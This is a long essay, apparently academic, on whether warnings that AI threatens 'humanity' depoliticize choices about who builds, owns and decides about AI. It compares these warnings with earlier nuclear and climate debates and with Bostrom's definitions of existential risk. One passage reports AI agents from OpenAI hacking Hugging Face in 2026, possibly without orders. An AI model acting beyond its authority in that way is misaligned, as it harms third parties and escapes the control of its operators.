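# Existential risk to "humanity" and the depoliticization of AI

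## What the argument says and the terms it needs

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence warning that several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the statement, issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the same day. The signatories it lists include prize-winning computer scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The signatories did not name anyone who builds these systems, owns them, or decides what happens to them.

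Critics and defenders of existential-risk arguments have long disputed whether that omission matters. Critics hold that talk of a threat to "humanity" hides a conflict over who builds AI, owns it, profits from it and decides about it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that such talk treats decisions about infrastructure, energy and labour as engineering matters when they ought to be democratic choices. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, argues that it leaves a small group of technologists to determine everybody's future. Defenders answer that some AI dangers, above all extinction, would strike everyone regardless of class or nation, so "humanity" is the correct name for those at risk. This can be called the shared-risk reply. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a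 philosophical analysis, adds in their defence that attention to the gravest risks strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

### Existential risk, species-level framing, depoliticization

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *The Precipice*, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might too. A high death toll alone is not enough, so a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would fall outside the definition. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, objects to this feature in the version that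 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002. Because the definition considers only the prospects of humanity as a whole, two catastrophes that leave those prospects the same count equally, regardless of whom they kill first or who caused them.

Species-level framing means describing a danger as a threat to humanity, without dividing people by class, nation or ownership. Bostrom (2013) does this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* when he writes of risks that "threaten the entire future of humanity". The signatories of 2023 did it without using the word "humanity", since extinction happens to a species. Ord has explained that his focus on humanity does not mean that only humans count, but this addresses a worry about animals and other beings, not the divisions among humans at issue here.

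The same danger can be described without this framing. One could say that a few companies are building, for their owners' profit, systems that their own chief executives think might kill everyone. The possible death toll is the same, but this description makes clear that some people are imposing the risk and others are only exposed to it.

Depoliticization, the third term, comes from political theory. It means presenting a matter of conflicting interests as one of shared necessity or expertise, so that people no longer contest it as politics. For example, a higher interest rate helps savers but hurts people with mortgages, and it may put some people out of work while it holds prices down. When a government hands the decision to a central bank, these interests still conflict, but voters can no longer settle the matter directly by changing the government, and they are given the decision as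 the judgement of economists. In *Tracing the political*, their edited collection of case studies, Flinders and Wood give monetary policy as an example of an issue that politicians have delegated and then portrayed as technocratic.

Handing interest rates to a central bank may well be wise, because a minister facing an election has more reason than a central banker to cut rates too soon. The term "depoliticized" therefore describes the move, and showing that the move was bad takes a further argument. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, a chapter on the management of economic crises, points out that those who run the state can increase their control by handing a contested decision to a body one step removed from them. Wood (2017) notes that they may also shift the blame for it.

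The political theorist Chantal Mouffe gives a reason to think that something is lost when an issue is depoliticized. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that political questions require a choice between conflicting alternatives, so experts cannot simply solve them. She also asked whether a single world order could ever be more than the dominance of one power that had concealed its rule "by identifying its interests with those of humanity". She was writing about states after the Cold War, but critics of AI warnings have much the same suspicion of technology companies.

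Mouffe's theory is stronger than the charge of depoliticization requires. She follows the German jurist Carl Schmitt in holding that every consensus rests on excluding somebody. If that is right, any broad agreement about AI is suspect, including an agreement to break up the companies, and the theory cannot be used to distinguish one warning from another. The charge needs only the weaker premise that people's interests conflict on this particular question and that the speaker has presented it as though they did not. Critics who make the charge have to show this case by case.

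Wood and Flinders (2014), in *Rethinking depoliticisation*, complained that earlier research had looked almost only at governments. Wood, in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, a blog post about their article, explains the three forms that they distinguish:

- Governmental depoliticization: ministers pass a decision to technocrats or arm's-length bodies, as with interest rates.
- Societal depoliticization: journalists, interest groups, politicians and others discuss an issue less than they used to, and it drops out of public debate.
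- Discursive depoliticization: people talk about an issue as if it were fate, or as if only one policy were available.

An issue can get a lot of public attention and still be depoliticized in the last form. Wood's example is immigration, which may fill the newspapers even when the only policy anyone discusses is limiting it as far as possible.

Counterparts in AI are easy to find. A government might leave the rules for dangerous systems to an expert institute, or reporters might lose interest in who owns the data centres. O'Sullivan writes that executives declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that would match people across most mental tasks) is coming whether we like it or not. This is discursive depoliticization in a pure form. The 2023 statement fits less well. A call to mitigate a risk assumes that people can do something about it, and the signatories wrote in their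 preamble that the aim was to "open up discussion", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. Critics can still object that the statement contains no choice between policies, but that omission proves little in a text of 22 words. They have to base the charge on what the speakers go on to propose or on what their listeners take from them.

### The four questions

Readers can ask four questions about any warning about AI: who would be harmed, who creates the danger, who benefits from taking the risk, and who decides. In the 2023 statement, the answer to the first is everyone, and the third and fourth have no answer. The signatories called for a "global priority" but did not specify who must prioritize it or whose budget would fund it.

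The words "from AI" give half an answer to the second question by treating the technology as the source of the danger. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Johnson and Verdicchio's caution that debates on AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people who drive the harm. Johnson and Verdicchio want the term "AI system" to cover the human actors as well as the software. Luccioni and LaCroix see the same confusion in reactions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the machine. Both descriptions could be true, since the agents may have done something that no one at OpenAI ordered, but people at OpenAI still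 built them and chose the safeguards. A full answer to the second question would need to include both the technology and the people behind it.

None of the four answers determines the others. A private company could build a system whose failure would kill everyone, with its shareholders taking the profits and its board deciding when to release it. If a group of states built the system in a single laboratory, paid the proceeds into a public fund and let their parliaments vote on each release, a failure would still kill everyone. The first answer can also change while the other three stay the same. The same company, with the same shareholders and board, could sell tenant-screening software, whose errors would harm people looking for a flat and hardly anyone else.

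This independence is only logical. In practice, who decides may well affect how likely the harm is, because a decision-maker who keeps the gains has a reason to accept more danger. That claim about incentives needs a separate argument.

The critics' suspicion can now take the form of a short piece of reasoning:

1. If AI causes human extinction, everyone suffers the harm.
2. So everyone has an interest in avoiding it.
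3. So what to do about AI is not a matter on which people's interests conflict.

The first two lines are hard to fault, but the third does not follow from them. Everyone aboard a sinking ship wants it to stay afloat, but someone's cargo has to be thrown overboard first, and maritime law has had a rule since antiquity for dividing that loss among the owners. Few defenders of the extinction warnings would state the third line, and the shared-risk reply does not require it. The charge is that listeners infer it when they hear only of "humanity", and that this benefits the people who would not have to give anything up.

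### Three claims that are not the charge

Critics seldom make the charge of depoliticization alone. Within a few pages, Luccioni and LaCroix treat the catastrophic scenarios as speculative, describe the alarm as "sophisticated marketing hype", argue that it can divert attention from documented harms, and conclude that it depoliticizes decisions that citizens ought to make together. O'Sullivan's essay has the same mixture. The four claims are different, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

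Disbelief in the danger is the easiest objection to separate from the depoliticization charge. A writer in The Nation, replying to the 2023 statement, compared the extinction threat to Saddam Hussein's "mythical" weapons of mass destruction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step that two well-known 2025 forecasts depend on: AI that rapidly improves itself, then superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), then goals that turn out lethal for people. Both writers address whether the danger exists, and someone could reject everything they say and still make the depoliticization charge.

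Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are from AlgorithmWatch, which says it takes long-term risks from AI seriously but thinks superintelligence gets far too large a share of the debate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they object to an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everybody agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy built around preventing it seems to take no side, and the people who write it can avoid seriously confronting democratic questions and trade-offs. This objection doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely, because people can agree that extinction would be bad and still disagree about what to give up to prevent it.

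The marketing claim concerns motives or effects on the market. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that when an executive says his product could destroy civilization, he implies that it is powerful and therefore valuable. O'Sullivan thinks that stories of superintelligence justify company valuations that ordinary business results would not support. Establishing either point requires evidence of what executives believe or how investors respond. The depoliticization charge requires neither, because a retired professor who owns no shares and sincerely fears the danger can present it as a matter for experts just as thoroughly as a chief executive can.

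The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention or policy away from present harms and from ownership. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out its premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the policy debate while they press for self-regulation, and lead companies to frame public discussion around the future. According to the argument, if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists and whether talk of existential risk causes it. The executives' prominence probably comes from the power and resources they already had, so it is doubtful that such talk causes it. The distraction claim is therefore causal, and researchers have tested it in several ways since 2024.

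Distraction is harder to separate from depoliticization than the other two cases are. If reporters stop writing about ownership because they are writing about extinction, that is both distraction and what Wood and Flinders call societal depoliticization. But depoliticization can also happen without distraction. Newspapers could cover biased hiring software and the water use of data centres as much as they ever did, and parliaments could legislate on both, while company boards and their safety engineers still decided whether to build superhuman systems, and how fast, and the public regarded that decision as a question for specialists.

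The argument also applies if the danger is real and the people who warn of it are sincere. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of extinction within twenty years if the companies carry on as they are, and everyone who says so believes it and has no money at stake. Governments could halt the work, slow it down, license a few companies to continue, or take it into public ownership. Under a halt, investors would lose their returns and some patients might lose a treatment. Licensing might favour the large companies that can afford to comply, which Luccioni and LaCroix fear is true of costly safety rules in general. Public ownership would give ministers a power that many citizens would not trust them with. The size of the risk matters to all of these choices, and a higher figure might leave a halt as the only sane option, in which case talk of necessity would be largely true. Even then, somebody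 would have to decide who pays for the halt and who enforces it, and people's interests differ on that. A speaker who presents one of these courses as simply what humanity requires, without mentioning who loses, has depoliticized the choice, even if the speaker is honest and the estimate is accurate.

Conversely, a false and dishonest claim can be thoroughly political, as it would be if a swindler invented an AI apocalypse to demand that the state seize three named companies.

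## Earlier disputes over "humanity": nuclear weapons and climate, 1932 to 2017

Suspicion of people who speak for humanity predates both AI and the atomic bomb. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), Carl Schmitt adapted a remark by the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon into the line "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He was thinking of wars and of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to keep the peace. Socialists had a similar dispute over nuclear weapons around 1980, and historians and geographers later had one over climate change. Many opponents in these disputes were on the same side politically, which makes it easier to see what they disagreed about.

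### Schmitt on wars for humanity

Schmitt thought that politics exists only where people can divide into friends and enemies who might, in the extreme case, kill one another. His argument about humanity starts from there:

1. Humanity includes every human being.
2. An enemy does not stop being human.
3. So humanity as a whole has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", and cannot wage war.
4. So when a state fights in humanity's name, it takes for itself a word that covers both sides.

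The fourth step implies that if one side fights for humanity, the other must be fighting against it, and people who believe this may treat their enemies as outlaws to whom no rules apply. Schmitt mentions in a note that the jurist Samuel Pufendorf approved of Francis Bacon's comment that nature itself had outlawed certain peoples, such as the Indians, for eating human flesh. Schmitt adds that the Indians of North America were then exterminated.

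The first three steps are true almost by definition, and the fourth is a fair comment on many wars. But nothing in the argument shows that everyone who invokes humanity is cheating. Schmitt himself says that people in the eighteenth century used the idea of humanity against the privileges of the aristocracy. They had an opponent, but it is hard to see whom they were cheating. Schmitt's career is another reason for caution, because he gave National Socialism intellectual support and was actively involved with it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records. The Nazis did not need to appeal to humanity to treat their enemies as less than human, so avoiding the word does not prevent such treatment.

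Many warnings of a shared danger name no enemy, and the four steps do not apply to them. Two other remarks in the book fit these warnings better. One is that people gain an advantage by calling their opponents political and themselves purely scientific or purely moral. Many socialists, for example, called the payments that France imposed on Germany "reparations" rather than "tribute" because it sounded more legal and less polemical. Schmitt thought "reparations" was the more political word, since it condemned the defeated country morally as well as taking its money. He also asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organisation, and he rejected the answer that things would administer themselves. A critic can ask the same question, who decides, of anyone who proposes a global remedy for a global danger.

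### The manifesto of 1955

The scientists who warned of nuclear war tried to speak for humanity without treating anyone as an enemy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described the danger in a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril", on 23 December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion should come next. In July 1955 Russell issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and promised to try to say no word that would appeal to one group rather than another. The Pugwash conferences of scientists later grew out of the manifesto.

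They based their claim that "All, equally, are in peril" on physics. One hydrogen bomb could destroy London, New York or Moscow, but they thought that losing everyone in all three cities would be one of the minor disasters of a war fought with such bombs, because the world might recover within a few centuries. They were more afraid of fallout. Radioactive dust had already reached Japanese fishermen and their catch, and nobody knew how widely it might spread. Dust drifting in the upper air endangers communists and anti-communists, owners and workers alike.

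The signatories also said they had not found that experts' views on the danger depended on politics, only on how much each expert knew, and that the men who knew most were the gloomiest. Schmitt distrusted this kind of scientific purity. It might have led to a proposal that experts should manage the problem, but the signatories instead asked governments to renounce war, warned that this would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", and admitted that most of them were not neutral between East and West. They acknowledged the conflict between the two sides and wanted it settled by some means other than war.

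The conflict also appears in the footnotes. The eleven signatories agreed about who was in danger, but not fully about who should give up what. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a Communist, wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which leaves room for revolutions and perhaps for wars of independence. He also wanted all parties to agree to any limits on sovereignty, in the interests of all, presumably so that strong states could not impose them on weak ones. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, would accept nuclear disarmament only as part of a balanced reduction of all armaments. A ban on nuclear weapons alone would have favoured the side with the larger army, which in Europe was the Soviet Union.

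The signatories also wrote that their own term "mankind" feels vague and abstract, so people scarcely imagine that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. Later critics had the opposite concern, that the word would sway listeners too easily.

### Thompson's "human issue"

In 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the British campaign against nuclear weapons revived after more than a decade of quiet. Its leading writer was E. P. Thompson, a socialist and a historian of the English working class. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, an essay for New Left Review, Thompson (1980) told his fellow Marxists that class analysis could not explain the danger they were in.

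Thompson began with what he admitted was a caricature of their view, in which imperialism causes the Cold War and the Bomb is only a thing, which cannot make history. On this view, preoccupation with an imaginary nuclear war is "diversionary" and leads to confusion in the class struggle. Thompson thought this argument was an excuse for doing nothing. Critics made the same claim of distraction about AI some forty years later.

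Thompson proposed instead the concept of exterminism, meaning the characteristics of a society that push it towards the extermination of multitudes. He did not think anybody intended this result. Weapons need laboratories, factories, secrecy, police and a public that will pay, and each of these creates jobs and careers that depend on more weapons. In the American budget for 1981, research on a single missile, the MX, cost about $1.5 billion. That was more than the combined research budgets of the departments of Labour, Education and Transportation, the environmental and drug regulators and the Center for Disease Control. He saw the same process in the Soviet Union, and wrote that both powers were military-industrial complexes rather than merely having them.

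This led him to disagree with Marxism. He argued that the exploited eventually organise against imperialism, whereas an arms race is between two equals who make each other stronger, and it ends by killing the people who profited along with everybody else. He concluded that "exterminism itself is not a 'class issue': it is a human issue." A campaign against it would need churches, trade unionists, ecologists, Labour supporters, dissidents in Eastern Europe and ordinary Soviet citizens to join and put aside their "secondary differences."

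Thompson conceded more than that slogan suggests, saying in the same passage that class struggle continues across the globe. He thought that the ruling groups of both blocs had come to need a permanent war crisis to justify their privileges and silence dissent. He was also careful about the word "human", and did not expect the end of all life, or even necessarily of all advanced economies. He thought a full exchange would destroy the civilization of the Northern hemisphere, but that Australia, Argentina and South Africa might survive fairly undamaged and one day come north to colonise "the European tribes". His claim about the number of victims was therefore weaker than the one Russell and Einstein had signed.

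It is also hard to call the essay depoliticizing, because Thompson names opponents, among them the arms makers, the police and the ideologists of both blocs, and wants a mass movement to beat them. The weak point is the phrase about secondary differences, because somebody has to decide which differences are secondary. Thompson counted the class question among them and accused those who kept raising it of singing along in "the choir of exterminism". This fits Schmitt's argument, since an appeal to all humanity had left other socialists outside it.

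### What the other socialists answered

None of Thompson's main critics denied that a nuclear war could kill people of every class. Chris Harman (1980), in *Marxism and the Missiles*, wrote that the arms race put the physical future of all classes at risk. He also accepted Thompson's picture of two elites trapped by their own competition, but he thought Marx had already explained how this happens. A factory owner who stops accumulating goes bankrupt because his rivals do not stop, so he must carry on even when he can see a crisis coming. According to Harman, military competition between states works in the same way and grows out of economic competition, so class relations produce the danger even if it threatens every class.

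Thompson had suggested that Oxford and Cambridge were well placed to begin the campaign because they lay close to the planned missile bases. Harman thought it strange to give such prominence to Britain's 45,000 university dons when the country had 12 million trade unionists. He was partly joking, but his serious point was that if the danger has no class character, a campaigner has no particular reason to look for support among workers and will tend to find it among people like himself.

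In Socialist Worker's *An Open Letter to EP Thompson* (1981), Ian Birchall granted that nuclear war was in no one's interest. Even if the bosses had deep shelters, they would come out into a poisoned world with nobody left to exploit. But he argued that the nuclear system did serve some people, who owed their profits or positions to the arms race and would accept the risk of a holocaust and hope that it never happened.

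Birchall's example was the Chemstar chemical factory in Manchester, which had blown up the month before. The owners had not wanted an explosion, but they had risked one by accepting imperfect safety standards to keep their profits up, as factory owners do. Birchall argued that the response would be to build a trade union strong enough to impose the standards, rather than to appeal to the owners' common interest with the workers in a safe factory.

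The analogy is good but imperfect. Birchall was sure that the owners of Chemstar had bought houses at a safe distance, which the owners of missile factories could not do, at least in the Northern hemisphere. Owners who would die in the accident have a reason for caution that absentee owners lack, but that reason may still be too weak. If the profits arrive every year and the accident may never come, they may take more risk than their neighbours would choose, since the neighbours get none of the profit. Thompson had explained the danger mostly by inertia and irrationality. Birchall could explain it by sensible people each making a selfish calculation, without denying that everyone might die.

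The critic Raymond Williams objected to another part of Thompson's theory. Thompson had asked what kind of society the new weapons would give us, as if weapons could make a society. In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, Williams replied that governments already burning cities from the air had deliberately sought, paid for and built the atomic bomb so that they could do so more completely.

Williams welcomed the revived movement and agreed about the horrors of nuclear war, but he thought that campaigners relied on them too heavily. He pointed out that defenders of the arms race were as quick as anyone to agree about the horrors, and then argued for deterrence. At its 1980 conference, the Labour Party passed motions that derived from three different campaigns: one for Britain to disarm alone, one for a Europe free of nuclear weapons, and one for disarmament through the United Nations. Whenever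 these differences needed discussion, people went back to describing what the bombs would do, and their agreement about the catastrophe helped them avoid choosing a policy.

The longest reply came from the American Marxist Mike Davis (1982), in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, a chapter of the collection *Exterminism and Cold War*. He admired Thompson's call to action, never doubted his sincerity, and accepted that Marxists had produced no proper theory of the arms race. But he noticed that in Thompson's account nobody in particular was responsible for exterminism, which came from fragments such as ambitious scientists, rival armed services and bureaucratic habit. Davis thought there was an understandable political motive for describing it this way. It let the peace movement avoid class analysis and naming opponents, which would have divided it. He called this "a benign sleight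 of hand" and suspected that it was inherent in how all peace movements talk. This was in effect a charge of depoliticization, though Davis did not use the term.

Davis also had a rival explanation for the nuclear build-up, which implied that some people were in more danger than others. If nuclear weapons serve only to deter an attack on their owner, thousands of extra warheads look irrational, and Thompson was right to look for irrational causes. But Davis thought the United States wanted nuclear superiority so that the Soviet Union would be afraid to interfere when American forces intervened against revolutions in poorer countries. He quoted Eugene Rostow, the head of the American arms control agency, who had testified that such superiority should let the country use force "with comparative freedom" in defence of its interests. The history of nuclear crises partly supports Davis. Washington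 had considered or threatened nuclear use over Korea, Indochina, the Taiwan Strait, Cuba and the Middle East, and almost never over Europe after 1950. On this reading, the likeliest nuclear war was a limited one whose first victims would live in the Third World, and calling the danger a human issue left out who would be hit first.

Davis still conceded the central point. He wrote that classes can miscalculate and that, in the age of the hydrogen bomb, a miscalculation could lead to mutual annihilation. Thompson's warnings about accidents and escalation, he agreed, needed "no further justification". Those warnings were borne out soon afterwards, in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The incident had nothing to do with revolution in the Third World.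 Davis's theory explains well why governments threatened to use nuclear weapons, but Thompson's better explains how a war that no government wanted could have begun.

### Gorbachev puts humanity above class

The argument among British and American socialists had little effect on any government, but it mattered much more when the Soviet leader took Thompson's side. Official Soviet doctrine had defined peaceful coexistence with the West as a specific form of class struggle. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, had this definition removed from the party programme. His book *Perestroika* (1987) put universal human values, above all the survival of humankind, before the interests of any class. His colleague Yegor Ligachev objected publicly in August 1988 that relations between states still had a class character. Gorbachev did not claim that the differences had gone, and told the United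 Nations that December that his country was not giving up its convictions or asking others to give up theirs.

This case is a test of Schmitt's line about cheating. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the cruise missiles that Thompson had campaigned against and the Soviet SS-20s. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. Gorbachev had invoked humanity and then gave up more than twice as many missiles as his opponent, so he was not obviously cheating. He did have interests of his own, since military spending was crippling the Soviet economy and the new language helped him against rivals in his party, but he could act on those interests and still make a real concession.

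The treaty also counts against one of the socialist replies, Birchall's claim that disarmament was quite impossible without a massive upheaval in the way society was organised. Two governments abolished an entire category of weapons while American capitalism carried on as before. Birchall could fairly answer that both sides kept thousands of other warheads, and that Soviet society was about to go through such an upheaval. Thompson had predicted that the blocs would begin to change once they had swung off their collision course. The order of events fits his prediction, since the two governments agreed to give up the missiles in 1987 and the Eastern bloc collapsed in 1989. Historians disagree about whether the peace movement deserves any credit for this.

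### Climate: a universal victim and a chemical enemy

In *Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave a more general reason to think that modern dangers affect all classes. The book appeared in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, and in English in 1992. Its best-known line is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Beck argued that industrial hazards eventually reach the people who produce or profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. For example, a rich country may sell its dangerous pesticides abroad, and its people may then eat them in imported fruit.

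Beck also conceded that risk often follows class, collecting at the bottom while wealth collects at the top, and that people with money can buy some safety. He expected buying safety to get harder as hazards became more general. This prediction may hold for some hazards and fail for others. For example, a household can filter its water much more easily than it can protect itself from radioactive rain.

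Climate change became the main test. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw thought that the universal language around it was doing political damage, and in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010) he tried to show how. He did not dispute that the climate was changing or that the change was serious. His subject was the way people talked about it. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Politicians, campaigners and journalists present climate change as a coming catastrophe that threatens life as we know it.
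2. The victim is humanity as a whole, or "the people". Divisions between rich and poor, or between those who decide and those who do not, disappear from the description.
3. The enemy is carbon dioxide. It appears as an intruder that has got into an otherwise healthy system, although the ordinary working of that system produces it.
4. The remedy is therefore to manage the gas, by capping it, pricing it and trading permits to emit it. Markets and governments can do this without changing very much else.
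5. People may still argue about technologies and prices, but nobody any longer appears as an opponent whose interests would have to lose.

Swyngedouw called the result post-political and compared it with populism, in which politicians also speak for a united people against an intruder. The comparison explains the third step. Campaigners who blame carbon dioxide for climate change spare the oil companies and everyone else who gains from burning fuel, just as populists who blame foreigners for unemployment spare employers.

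The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is open to doubt. Carbon dioxide is the main cause of the warming, and scientists who measure it can also work out which countries, companies and households emitted it. The description of climate politics as free of conflict was also too strong for its time. Only rich countries accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 nearly collapsed over how to divide the burden. Swyngedouw can reply with the narrower and more plausible claim that these were quarrels between states, and that the class divisions inside each state stayed out of sight.

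### Are there lifeboats for the rich?

Dipesh Chakrabarty made roughly the same argument about climate that Thompson had made about nuclear weapons. In *The Climate of History* (2009), Chakrabarty, a historian of the left known for his work on India's colonial past and its labouring poor, argued that the history of capitalism was not enough to explain the crisis and that historians would also have to think of human beings as a species. He wrote that people can live only within certain physical limits, which do not depend on whether their society is capitalist or socialist.

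He raised the objection he expected from his colleagues, that a word like "species" includes the world's poor, who emit so little, when the blame lies with rich nations and the richer classes in poor ones. He accepted that climate change would worsen inequality and that some people would gain from it for a time, but he did not think the whole crisis could be reduced to a story about capitalism. The rich can usually save themselves in an ordinary economic slump, he argued, but in this crisis there were "no lifeboats" for the rich and the privileged. He cited the drought in Australia and recent fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California.

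Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, two scholars of human ecology in Sweden, replied in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), beginning with who was responsible for emissions. According to the figures they used, in the early twenty-first century the richest 7 per cent of the world's people produced 50 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions, and the poorest 45 per cent produced 7 per cent. On those figures, the average person in the richest group emitted about 46 times as much as the average person in the poorest. The advanced capitalist countries had 18.8 per cent of the world's population in 2008 but had emitted 72.7 per cent of the carbon dioxide since 1850.

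They also argued from history that a small number of British factory owners had chosen coal-fired steam power for their own reasons, and that most people alive at the time had no say in it. Attributing the result to the whole species, they said, makes a decision by a few people look like a consequence of human nature, which politics cannot change.

Malm and Hornborg wrote that for as long as there are human societies on Earth, there will be lifeboats for the rich and privileged. They pointed to the contrasts between black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, between Haiti and Manhattan after Hurricane Sandy, and between Bangladesh and the Netherlands as the sea rises.

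These are two separate objections. The emissions figures support only the first, because they show who created the danger but not who will suffer from it. The examples of Katrina and Bangladesh bear on who suffers, and on that question Malm and Hornborg have the better argument. Chakrabarty's Californians lost their houses, but people in wealthy neighbourhoods generally have insurance, savings and somewhere else to stay. However, Malm and Hornborg promised lifeboats only while human societies exist, so their claim does not cover a catastrophe that leaves no societies behind. They did not pursue this exception.

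Chakrabarty answered his critics again in *Climate and Capital* (2014), where he asked readers to imagine a world with the same number of people and the same cheap fossil fuel, but with prosperity shared much more evenly. He argued that this world would be fairer but its climate crisis would be worse, because people who are now poor would emit more. This holds if their emissions rise towards those of the rich. If everyone emitted as much as the richest 7 per cent in Malm and Hornborg's figures, total emissions would be about seven times higher, whereas if everyone emitted the present average, the total would not change. The thought experiment shows that a more equal world would not necessarily be cooler. It does not show that capitalism is not to blame, because Chakrabarty stipulates that his fairer world still runs on fossil fuel, and his critics blame capitalism for that.

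In 2017 Chakrabarty defended the same position in *The Politics of Climate Change Is More Than the Politics of Capitalism*. By then the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Chakrabarty agreed that the rich had done most of the damage and that the poor would suffer first, and Malm and Hornborg did not deny that the climate could become dangerous for everybody. They still disagreed about whether historians need the concept of "the species" to understand the crisis, or whether it only obscures who caused it.

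Whether the rich have a lifeboat depends on the danger. Climate harm varies in severity, and money buys some protection at every level. A family with savings can install air conditioning, move to higher ground or pay more for food after a bad harvest, and a rich country can build sea walls. These defences have limits, but over the range of warming most people were discussing in 2014, they work well enough to make class and nationality matter a great deal.

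Money would buy much less in a full nuclear exchange. A deep shelter might keep its owner alive through the blast and the first weeks of fallout, but wealth is mostly a claim on other people's work, and as Birchall saw, that claim is worthless when those people are dead. The same doubt applies to the shelters in some AI scenarios. Even a nuclear war would not harm everyone exactly equally. If Thompson was right about the Southern hemisphere, a poor farmer in Argentina would have had a better chance of surviving than a banker in London.

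## How existential risk came to be defined by species, 2002 to 2022

Russell and Thompson each had a single danger in mind. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed one category for all dangers of that size, from asteroids to badly programmed machines, and needed a definition that excluded lesser disasters. Researchers on AI risk still use versions of that definition, which critics have attacked for leaving out who suffers, who gains and who decides.

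### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured a danger by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would hurt each of them) and its probability. The first two make a grid of six boxes, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
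| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom calls a disaster endurable if people can recover from it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. He counts a danger as existential only if it is both global and terminal. Such a danger would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

Genocide therefore falls one row below existential risk in Bostrom's table. He noted that it had annihilated several American Indian nations, and he put permanent enslavement in the same category. He classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as global but endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that it might be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. He warned that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but he also wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole,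 the worst wars and plagues so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

Bostrom gave his reasons more fully in 2013. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between the first two. Parfit thought it was between the last two, because only the third outcome also destroys all the history that would have followed. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

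The sum depends on two assumptions, which Bostrom called a simplification. One is that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. The other is that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived. From these he argued for maxipok, a rule he had first proposed in 2002: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

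Toby Ord's shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also treats humanity as a single whole that either keeps its prospects or loses them. It has since become a standard definition in work on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, uses it for the most serious part of a wider class of catastrophes that starts at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

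### Two futures with the same score

Suppose two plans for developing AI each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under the first, the gains are widely shared, and everyone has a welfare of 10 on some scale. Under the second, a few people own the machines, and one person in ten has a welfare of 55 while the other nine have 5 each.

People who follow maxipok look only at the chance of an OK outcome, without considering anyone's welfare. That chance is 90 per cent for both plans, so the plans tie. To break the tie, they might go back to the theory behind the rule and add up everyone's welfare. Ten people with a welfare of 10 each make 100, and so do one person at 55 and nine at 5. Multiplying by the 90 per cent chance gives both plans an expected total of 90, so they tie again.

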